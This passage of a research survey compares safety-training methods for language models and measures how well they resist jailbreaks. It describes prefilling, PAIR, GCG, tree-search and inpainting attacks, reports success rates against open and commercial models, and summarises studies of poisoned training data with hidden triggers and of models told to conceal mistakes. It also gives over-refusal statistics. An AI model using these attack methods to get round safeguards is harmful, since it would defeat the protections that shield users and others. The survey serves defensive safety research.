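| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% → 15.4% | 14.8% → 6.4% | 5.7% → 2.3% | 25.8% → 33.8% |
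| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% → 3.9% | 4.6% → 11.9% | 3.8% → 0% | 22.0% → 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% → 1.9% | 8.1% → 6.2% | 0.2% → 0% | 8.6% → 12.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% → 32.3% | 13.9% → 6.3% | 14.3% → 3.6% | 34.8% → 25.8% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% → 8.8% | 8.0% → 4.1% | 8.2% → 0.4% | 18.0% → 20.5% |

OPSA did better against prefilling on every model. This fits the theorem, because prefilling puts the model in the kind of state that stored refusals leave out. On 500 harmful prompts, the largest differences between the smallest Qwen model and its safety-prompted teacher came in the first 10 tokens of the answer, often at openers such as "Sure" and "Here".

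OPSA did worse against PAIR on three of the five models. PAIR can keep changing the prompt until the model no longer treats the request as harmful. Practice at recovering from a bad opening is less useful if the model doesn't recognize that anything is wrong.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues found that consistency training on stored answers also worked well against prefilling, while methods that match internal activations either failed or suppressed harmless behaviour too. Fresh answers are therefore probably not the only way to fix this weakness.

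OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe may also have other causes. OPSA learns from the teacher's whole distribution at each token, while ThinkSafe learns only from the token in the stored answer. OPSA also chose the teacher's instruction from 30 candidates by counting how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, so some of the gain could come from a better instruction. In a separate test of three instructions, this rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and on all three models tested, a higher rate led to fewer harmful answers after training.

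### When the teacher can no longer help

The theorem assumes that mistakes are easy to repair. *EOPSA* tests a similar assumption by having a model begin an unsafe answer and measuring how often its safety-prompted teacher can finish it safely. The teacher succeeded less often when the unsafe opening was longer. Early in training, it met the researchers' 75% standard only for 128-token openings, the shortest of the three lengths tested.

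EOPSA therefore starts with short answers and allows longer ones as the teacher becomes able to correct them, since answers the teacher can't correct aren't useful for training. In one training run, the limit rose to 1,024 tokens at step 50. On Qwen3-1.7B, the average safety score was 82.8% with a fixed limit of 1,024 tokens, 84.2% with a fixed limit of 128, and 86.1% with the adaptive limit.

EOPSA also trains on only about 2% of the tokens it samples, those where the teacher starts to object, considers the risk or names the harm. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the difference between model and teacher, but most of those were unrelated to safety and differed because the instruction had changed the teacher's style.

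The table compares it with other methods on Qwen3-1.7B. The safety column gives the average share of harmful requests that the model resisted on four fixed tests, and the last column gives the average score on four tests of maths, science and programming.

| Method | Who writes the training answers | Safety | Needless refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 54.4% | 0.2% | 62.8% |
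| STAR-1 | Another model, in advance | 88.3% | 22.8% | 57.3% |
| ThinkSafe | The starting model, in advance | 79.5% | 2.6% | 60.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | The current model | 83.7% | 13.4% | 60.0% |
| OPSA | The current model | 88.7% | 10.6% | 59.9% |
| EOPSA | The current model | 91.2% | 6.2% | 61.7% |

STAR-1, which copies another model's answers, was almost as safe as OPSA on these tests but refused more than twice as many harmless requests. Attack success alone would have given a developer little reason to sample fresh answers.

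The gain over OPSA was similar on two other models, at 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points. But the second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, refused 14.6% of harmless requests after EOPSA, compared with 12.6% after OPSA. All four safety tests use fixed prompts, so these results don't show whether training on so few tokens works against an attacker that adapts.

### A reward instead of a teacher

With reinforcement learning, a model can learn from its own answers without a teacher. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a method they call TARS to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about a request before answering it. The model was first trained to imitate a small set of reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. It then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a program scored them for safety if the prompt was harmful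 and for helpfulness if it was harmless.

The supervised baseline used the same starting checkpoint, the same prompts and about the same amount of compute. It trained on eight DeepSeek-R1 answers per prompt instead of its own answers. Some of the harmful prompts came from automated attacks on the starting checkpoint, but both methods trained on them, so they can't explain a difference in results.

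The researchers attacked both models with PAIR and GCG. GCG's optimised strings often stopped the models from finishing their reasoning properly. The table gives the share of attacks that each model resisted.

| Attack | Answers counted | TARS | Supervised baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Reasoning finished properly | 94.5% | 73.0% |
| GCG | Reasoning finished properly | 92.8% | 82.7% |
| GCG | Reasoning broken off | 83.8% | 78.9% |

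GCG broke off the reasoning in 31% of TARS's answers and 8% of the baseline's. Weighting the two GCG rows by these shares gives overall rates of about 90% for TARS and 82% for the baseline. TARS therefore still has an advantage when the broken answers are counted, though a smaller one than in the first GCG row.

Unlike OPSA, TARS did much better than its baseline against PAIR, possibly because the baselines differ. OPSA's baseline, ThinkSafe, trains the model to imitate its own earlier answers, while the TARS baseline trains it to imitate a different model's. The TARS baseline therefore has the disadvantages of both stored answers and answers from another model. TARS also gets information about safety from its reward that its baseline never receives.

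Reinforcement learning also risks teaching the model to refuse too often. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the model's answers became short and it began refusing harmless requests, because a bare refusal gets the highest safety score. Mixing in harmless prompts with a separate score for helpfulness prevented this. The choice of prompts still matters, even when the model generates new answers throughout training.

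### Whether the safety lasts

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for another task, and this can undo its safety training even if the new data is harmless. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on its own fresh answers makes safety last longer. The teacher model, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned about safety during its initial training, from web text that its developers had rewritten to remove or explain harmful content. The student model was an ordinary model of the same size.

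The researchers trained several versions of the student, gave all of them the same standard safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school maths problems. The table gives the average attack success rate on four sets of plain harmful requests.

| Training of the student | Before maths | After maths |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SafeLM grades the student's answers | 0.2% | 5.2% |
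| SafeLM writes the answers | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| An ordinary safety-trained teacher grades the student's answers | 1.8% | 15.8% |

The two students that learned from SafeLM looked almost identical before the maths training, but afterwards the one that had learned from its own answers was much safer. Sampling the student's own answers was not enough by itself, since a student that learned in the same way from an ordinary teacher also lost its safety.

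Besides using answers from different sources, the two SafeLM versions measured the distance between student and teacher in opposite directions. When Shang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the maths data, the advantage over standard safety training shrank, and it disappeared once those examples made up 20% of the data. The study used only one safety-pretrained teacher.

Whether safety behavior lasts through later training is a separate question from whether it resists new attacks, because later training changes the model but not the harmful requests. But the result shows that two models with equal scores on a fixed test can differ in ways the test doesn't detect, as the Qwen models did in Han and colleagues' experiment.

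### Evidence that a model's own text can transfer worse

Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that a model's own mistakes were worse material for honesty training than mistakes it had not made, the opposite of what they expected. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short conversations in which the model gives a wrong answer to a factual question and then, when asked, admits that it was wrong. One version used wrong answers the model had given, and the other used wrong answers it had never given. The questions and the wording were otherwise the same.

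To test transfer, the researchers attributed a correct or incorrect answer to the model and told it to defend the answer and conceal any mistake. They then asked the model whether the answer was true. The score is the model's confession rate after incorrect answers minus its rate after correct ones. The model trained on mistakes that weren't its own scored 48, while the one trained on its own mistakes scored 5, about the same as the original model. The gap was larger when the model acted as a tutor with a secret goal and had to reveal the goal when questioned.

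On questions that the original model usually answered correctly, the model trained on mistakes that were not its own was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference in honesty and found evidence against both. The first was that the model believes its own mistakes and so doesn't learn to confess anything, but training on mistakes it made often worked about as well as training on mistakes it made rarely. The second was that the model learns only to disown its own answers, but both models rejected foreign wrong answers 89% of the time. A simpler possibility, which the researchers did not test, is that the foreign mistakes changed the model more, which would account for both the wider honesty and the lost accuracy.

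The result comes from one model and mostly from single training runs. The honesty experiment also used the model's text differently from OPSA, in which the model writes an answer and training corrects it. The experiment collected the model's mistakes before training and made them part of the training examples, without resampling. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that training text always transfers better if it comes from the model itself.

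Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Conditional misalignment*. They studied models that learn bad behaviour from narrow data and then misbehave more widely. Several remedies seemed to remove this wider misbehaviour, but it came back when a prompt resembled the training data. For example, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful or malicious answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

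One remedy was to add an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. This left less hidden misbehaviour if the model had written the training data itself, but did not eliminate it. Here too the data was stored before training, and the aim was to limit the damage from bad examples, so the study provides little evidence about how well refusals transfer. It does show that a model trained on its own text can pass a standard test and still fail on prompts the test leaves out.

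### What fixed prompts still limit

In these comparisons, training on answers freshly sampled from the model, with the prompts unchanged, often improves safety on attacks outside the training set and usually does less damage to other abilities. Each study also changes the loss, the teacher or the amount of training, so none fully isolates the effect of fresh sampling.

The gains also seem to depend on how close the new attacks are to the training prompts. Han and colleagues trained on role-play jailbreaks, many of them made with PAIR, and their models resisted almost all attacks from an attacker that started with examples of the same kind. OPSA used prompts from a general safety dataset, and it did not reliably outperform training on stored answers against PAIR. The two studies used different models and baselines, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the theorem, which guarantees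 better behaviour only on the kinds of prompts a model has trained on.

These comparisons don't show whether on-policy sampling finds new harmful inputs. Han and colleagues used the same 100 jailbreaks throughout training, and the new attacks in their study came from the separate attacker, which they used only for testing. This attacker got harmful answers to 14 of 83 requests from the Qwen3-4B model trained on stored answers, which had resisted every fixed jailbreak. Some of the difference is explained by the number of attempts, since the attacker had up to 40 per request and the fixed test had one. Even so, a developer who wanted to train on those 14 attacks would have had to search for prompts, however well the model learned from its own answers.

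## Whether the gains hold against unseen attacks

Most of the training methods described so far protect against some attacks that were not in the training data. Whether they also protect against later attacks depends on how those attacks differ from the ones used in training.

### Five degrees of "unseen"

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse the forged doctor's note when the user asks for it as a film prop. A later attack can differ from that prompt in five ways:

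1. **A new harmful request.** The user asks for a forged payslip as a film prop.
2. **A new phrasing.** The user still wants the doctor's note as a prop, but says it is for a school play.
3. **A new attack method.** The user asks in the past tense, or adds a string of characters that a program has optimised.
4. **An attacker optimised against the finished model.** A person or program tries disguises on the trained model and revises them until one works.
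5. **A new setting.** The user spreads the request over a long conversation, puts it in an image or writes it in another language.

The list runs roughly from easy to hard, but a fixed prompt in another language may be easier to resist than a persistent attacker writing in English. The table sorts the main results from earlier experiments by the hardest degree each experiment tested.

| Hardest degree tested | Source | Result |
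|---|---|---|
| New requests | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | Past-tense attacks on held-out requests fell from 74% to zero |
| New phrasings | *GPT-Red* | GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of direct injections from the attacker it had trained on |
| New methods | *WildTeaming at Scale* | Users' jailbreak templates fell from 66.0% to 14.0% |
| New methods | Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Attack success fell by 10% to 30% |
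| New methods | Wang, Qin and colleagues | Past-tense attacks worked 17% of the time after reasoning training and 50% after refusal training |
| Optimised attacker | Diao and colleagues | An attacker trained on the previous version still succeeded 74% of the time |
| Optimised attacker | Han and colleagues | A trained attacker broke at most 1.2% of requests after training on fresh answers, and up to 16.9% after stored ones |
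| Optimised attacker | Kim and colleagues | The model resisted 94.5% of PAIR attacks, compared with 73.0% for its supervised baseline |
| Optimised attacker | Paulus and colleagues | PAIR succeeded on 7.2% of requests, compared with 37.2% for Self-RedTeam |
| New setting | Liu and colleagues | Multi-turn attacks fell by 8 to 34 percentage points |

Only one of these experiments tested a new setting, and none used images. The term "optimised attacker" also covers attacks of very different strength. PAIR revises its prompts based on the target's replies, but it was not designed to beat these defences.

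### What happened when attacks adapted

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapting their methods to each one. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the target's responses and uses the best prompts to propose better ones. The researchers ran versions based on gradients, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and held a competition for more than 500 human attackers. They checked the successful automated attacks by hand.

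| Kind of defence | Number tested | Attack success after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on existing attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate filter for suspicious text | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| A hidden check the attacker isn't supposed to know | 2 | 95% for one; the attack also bypassed the other |

Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The three trained models did no better than the rest. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed on 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. Circuit breakers, which had cut the success rate of users' jailbreaks to 5% in one of Liu and colleagues' tests, failed on every HarmBench request.

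Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise. They think adversarial training has produced meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used there. This favours self-play over a static dataset, but the evidence they cite for this comes mainly from image classifiers. None of the 12 defences was a chatbot trained by self-play, so the study doesn't show how well one would have resisted the attacks.

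The attackers also had large computing budgets, because the aim was to test whether they could break a defence, not how much computation that would take. A defence that multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs can still be useful, as Anthropic's tests with Anvil showed.

Testing with fixed attacks can even make the weaker of two defences look stronger. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) takes the two forms of consistency training from Irpan and colleagues' study and tests them on models that reason before answering. One form uses stored answers, and the other matches internal activations, in this study at the last few tokens before the model starts to write.

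On gpt-oss-20b, fixed prompt injections from one benchmark succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on answers and 29.6% after training on activations. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each finished model, using a different benchmark. These attackers succeeded on 57.4% of examples against the model trained on answers and 37.0% against the model trained on activations. Activation training also did better against trained attackers on most of the other models. The exceptions were Phi-4-reasoning, where training on answers resisted injections better, and Gemma 4, where neither method withstood them.

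### Adaptive and fixed attacks on Anthropic's models

The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke came mostly from research papers. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) instead tested three commercial models from Anthropic (Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1), using an open-source attack program called HackAgent. The attacks covered 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open model with its refusals removed wrote the adaptive attacks.

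To remove false alarms, Franco had a panel of five models, each from a different company, judge every answer that a scorer had flagged as a possible success during the attack. An answer counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated it harmful. For PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 15.5% of the flagged answers. The panel judged only flagged answers, so the study's rates leave out any jailbreaks that the scorer missed.

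| Attack | How it works | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | Tries several rewrites at once and develops the most promising | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR | Revises a prompt after each refusal | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | Not run |
| Persuasion (PAP) | Reframes the request once, without feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | Applies a cipher, template or similar change | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

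The rates for fixed disguises look especially low because of how the study counts attempts. Each request went through six disguises, each counted as a separate attempt, whereas a whole tree search counted as one. Fixed disguises produced 80 confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8. Even if each came from a different request, fixed disguises would have broken only 1.0% of the requests, far below the 8.52% for tree search.

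Franco's explanation is that safety training has largely blocked the well-known fixed tricks, while an attacking model can give each request a plausible context. For instance, it might present a request for manipulation tactics as coming from a researcher who studies coercion. Long searches added less than one might expect, since slightly more than half of the tree search's successes against the two Fable models came at its first step.

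The persuasion results suggest that fitting the reframing to the request can matter as much as adapting it to the target. On Fable 5.1, a single reframing without feedback worked almost as often as a full tree search. On Fable 5, the single reframing almost never worked, and the search worked much more often.

Fable 5 also gave no answer to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search attempts that got an answer, the two models failed at nearly the same rate, 9.7% and 10.1%. Not answering stops an attack, but a model that often gives no answer may also leave legitimate requests unanswered.

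The ranking of the models is less certain than the gap between attacks, because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. The study also can't show which training method stopped the fixed tricks from working, because Anthropic's safety data is private and may contain those tricks.

### Training on one attack and testing on others

Transfer to unseen attacks is easier to judge in experiments that control which attacks are used in training. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) worked mostly with classifiers, such as a spam detector, because a wrong label is easy to check. They trained models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters against GCG's optimised strings. In each round, they generated 200 new attacks on the current model, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacks from the pool and ordinary text.

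| Attack used for testing | Protection after training on GCG strings at the end of the text |
|---|---|
| BEAST, another way to optimise a string | Improved at every model size |
| GCG string placed 90% of the way through the text | Carried over well to large models, less to small ones |
| GCG string placed at the start | Did not carry over reliably at any size |

The transfer failed when the researchers moved the string to the start of the text, even though the attack method was the same. The successful transfer to BEAST was also an easier test, because BEAST is a weaker attack than GCG. When the researchers trained on random strings and tested on GCG, attack success against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models benefited less.

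Among models without safety training, larger ones were sometimes more robust, but not always. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) likewise found that size did not predict robustness among seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing power an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender trains for longer. If the defender spends D and the attacker needs A, the relationship is roughly

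A = c × Dˢ

where c and s are constants for a given model. In their spam experiment, s was below 1 at every size. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's spending would raise the attacker's by only 41%. Larger models had a higher c, so the defender could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued.

Chatbot experiments from 2026 report broader transfer, sometimes with very little variety in the training attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects attention heads and adjusts how strongly they act. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and GCG strings to the training data raised this only to 96.58%, although an average can hide a weakness to one type of attack. In both cases the model also refused about 10% of the harmless prompts in an over-refusal test.

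Plain harmful requests are not always enough to test a model's safety. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, used GCG to optimise adversarial strings against 13 open models. Models trained to refuse through supervised fine-tuning alone looked safe on plain requests, but the strings easily jailbroke them. Most of those strings also worked on new harmful requests. Models trained on preferences were much harder to jailbreak, but some of them had also been through extensive human red-teaming, so the training method may not fully explain the difference.

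*Snare* (2026) presents a defence aimed at optimised strings, but it also helped against other attacks. The average success rate fell from 38% to 4% for human-written jailbreaks, from 41% to 8% for attacks that restructure the language of a request, and from 17% to 6% for PAIR. The researchers compared the defence with ordinary refusal training and concluded that exposure to the same harmful requests did not explain the protection.

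*CHASE* (2026) comes closest to testing whether the source of the prompts matters. It uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to rewrite harmful requests without templates. The researchers trained one defender on these rewrites and another on stored PAIR prompts, using the same two training stages for both. They report that the defender trained on the rewrites was better protected against a range of other attacks. That defender also refused too many harmless requests involving fiction, role-play and games, so some of its protection may have come from refusing such framings in general.

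Transfer between settings has had less testing. *TRACE* (2026) trains a model to reason about a whole conversation instead of only the latest message. This lowered the success of all seven attacks in its main evaluation on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and the defence also held against AutoDAN-Turbo, a strong single-message attack. Transfer from conversations to single messages is probably easier than the reverse, since a single message is a very short conversation.

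### Seeking transfer without finding prompts

Activation-based adversarial training changes the model's internal activations directly, without searching for a disguised prompt, until the model is likely to write the forged note. It then trains the model to refuse despite those changes. If many different disguises affect the activations in similar ways, this training could protect against disguises that nobody has written yet.

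For a harmful request x with internal activations h(x), a typical objective is

min over weights, max over δ, of log P(harmful answer | h(x) + δ) − log P(refusal | h(x) + δ)

The inner step searches for the disturbance δ that most favours the harmful answer over the refusal. The outer step changes the weights to reverse that preference. Limiting the size of δ, or the number of steps used to find it, keeps it from becoming arbitrarily strong.

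*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tested three groups of models on new classes of attack. One group was trained on disturbed inputs, another on disturbed activations, and the third on random disturbances of the same size. Comparing against the third group separates the effect of searching for the worst disturbance from the effect of merely adding noise.

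*Steering Beyond the Support* (ICML 2026) trains a small mechanism to push a model's activations back towards refusal while the model is in use. The training needs no jailbreak prompts because it simulates successful jailbreaks by shifting the activations of harmful requests that the model already refuses. Attack success was mostly below 5% across three models and six established kinds of jailbreak. Prompts optimised against the steering mechanism itself would be a harder test.

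Earlier defences of this type failed against trained attackers. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* trained an attacker that first learned strategies from published jailbreak papers. The attacker succeeded 73% of the time against a model defended with representation rerouting, the technique behind circuit breakers, and 57% of the time against a model it had not practised on, which was defended with latent adversarial training.

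Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested whether sampled prompts add anything to such disturbances. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. This ability, called inpainting, lets the model take a harmful answer and write prompts that might have come before it. For each of 100 harmful requests, they sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the target, which gave them a fixed set of 1,600 target-adaptive prompts.

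They then trained Llama-3-8B on these prompts, disturbances, or both. The Best-of-N attack sends many randomly altered versions of a request. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any of five attacks succeeded.

| Training | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Disturbances, original prompts | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Sampled prompts, no disturbances | 88% | 23% | 88% |
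| Sampled prompts and disturbances | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training with activation disturbances mostly protected the model against best-of-N attacks, but not against fluent prompts written by the diffusion model. Training only on sampled prompts mostly protected it against those fluent prompts but left it almost as vulnerable to best-of-N as before. This is good evidence that finding new prompts is still necessary when activation-based training is used.

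### Other explanations for transfer

A model trained on adaptive prompts may resist an unseen attack because it had more training, not because of the prompts themselves. On-policy consistency training, for instance, took about 16 hours, while its baseline took 20 minutes. To control for this, a comparison run on static prompts should use the same number of prompts, sampled answers and weight updates.

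Hu and colleagues gave all the models they trained the same number of updates and varied how many different prompts each harmful request had. Increasing that number from one to 16 cut the inpainting attack's success rate from 54% to 22%, so the benefit of the new prompts doesn't seem to come only from extra training. But the search that produced them also used computing power, which a static run could use for something else.

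Adaptive prompts may also help because they are varied, not because they fit the target's current weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues' adaptively collected statements, for example, were more varied than the ordinary ones. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue that most new jailbreaks recombine a common set of skills, and report that training on diverse combinations of those skills generalises well to unseen attacks. If they are right, a static dataset with the right variety might do as well as an adaptive attacker.

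Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, measured how useful different attacks are to a defender. If v(S) is how safe the model is after its developers use a set of attacks S, then the gain from adding attack a is

v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S)

A second attack that exposes the same weakness as the first adds little, however often it succeeds.

In one experiment, the researchers put examples of refused attacks into the prompt of Llama-3-8B. The rankings of ten attacks by success and by usefulness had a correlation of only 0.215. Optimised strings succeeded most often but came seventh in usefulness, while role-play never succeeded but came second. In another experiment, on a small Mistral model, the best pair of attacks scored 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.57 for the two most successful attacks. Both experiments changed the prompt and not the weights, so the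 rankings might differ after training.

Hu and colleagues found that, among prompts from the same generator, training on the more effective ones did give more protection. They compared training on the 16 most effective prompts per request with training on the 16 least effective, adjusting for how often the models answered harmless questions. The model trained on the most effective prompts resisted 78% of inpainting attacks, and the other resisted 39%. A developer may therefore do best to choose a varied set of methods and then, within each method, keep the prompts that work on the target model. One could separate the effects of variety and adaptation by training a second model on static prompts with the same mix of subjects and tactics, chosen without testing them on the target.

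General over-refusal can also look like transfer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that some developers may train a system to recognise the features of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when it is harmless. The benchmark measures how far the share of safe answers drops under attack, so a system that falls from 99% to 85% scores worse than one that falls from 75% to 70%, although it is safer both with and without an attack.

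The remedy is to pair each test attack with a harmless prompt that uses the same framing, then compare attack success between models that refuse the same share of the harmless prompts. For *CHASE*, that would mean testing both defenders on harmless stories and role-plays.

Sometimes the test attacks come from the same source as the training attacks. Hu and colleagues report an advantage over training with disturbances alone, but almost all of it comes from inpainting, the attack that also produced their training prompts. On the other four attacks, success rates against Llama-3-8B were 0% to 13% with disturbances alone and 0% to 8% with sampled prompts added. The sampled prompts helped against PAIR but made GCG slightly more successful. Shah and colleagues' trained jailbreak attacker started from PAIR-style examples, and the models it attacked had been trained on PAIR jailbreaks.

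A crossed experiment would test whether protection against one source of attacks extends to another. Researchers would take two unrelated attack generators, train a separate model on prompts from each, and attack both models with both generators. If each model resisted only the generator it was trained on, the protection would be specific to that source. If both models resisted both generators, that would be much stronger evidence of transfer. The harmful requests would also have to differ between training and testing, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

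Using the same judge for training and testing can create the same illusion. Self-RedTeam used WildGuard as its training judge. If its defender learned to give harmful answers that WildGuard misses, a test scored by WildGuard would miss them too. Hu and colleagues used StrongREJECT both to select training prompts and to score the finished models, but they did not use its scores to directly reward the model's answers.

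The choice of judge can change the result. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used evaluation methods and notes that one may count an answer as a success while another rejects it. In Franco's study, Fable 5.1 was less robust than Opus 4.8 when at least three of the five judges had to agree, but more robust when one or two votes were enough. To check whether using the same judge for training and testing affected the result, researchers can save the answers from the original test, score them with a judge that had no part in training, and have people label a random sample that includes answers both judges passed. This requires no new training.
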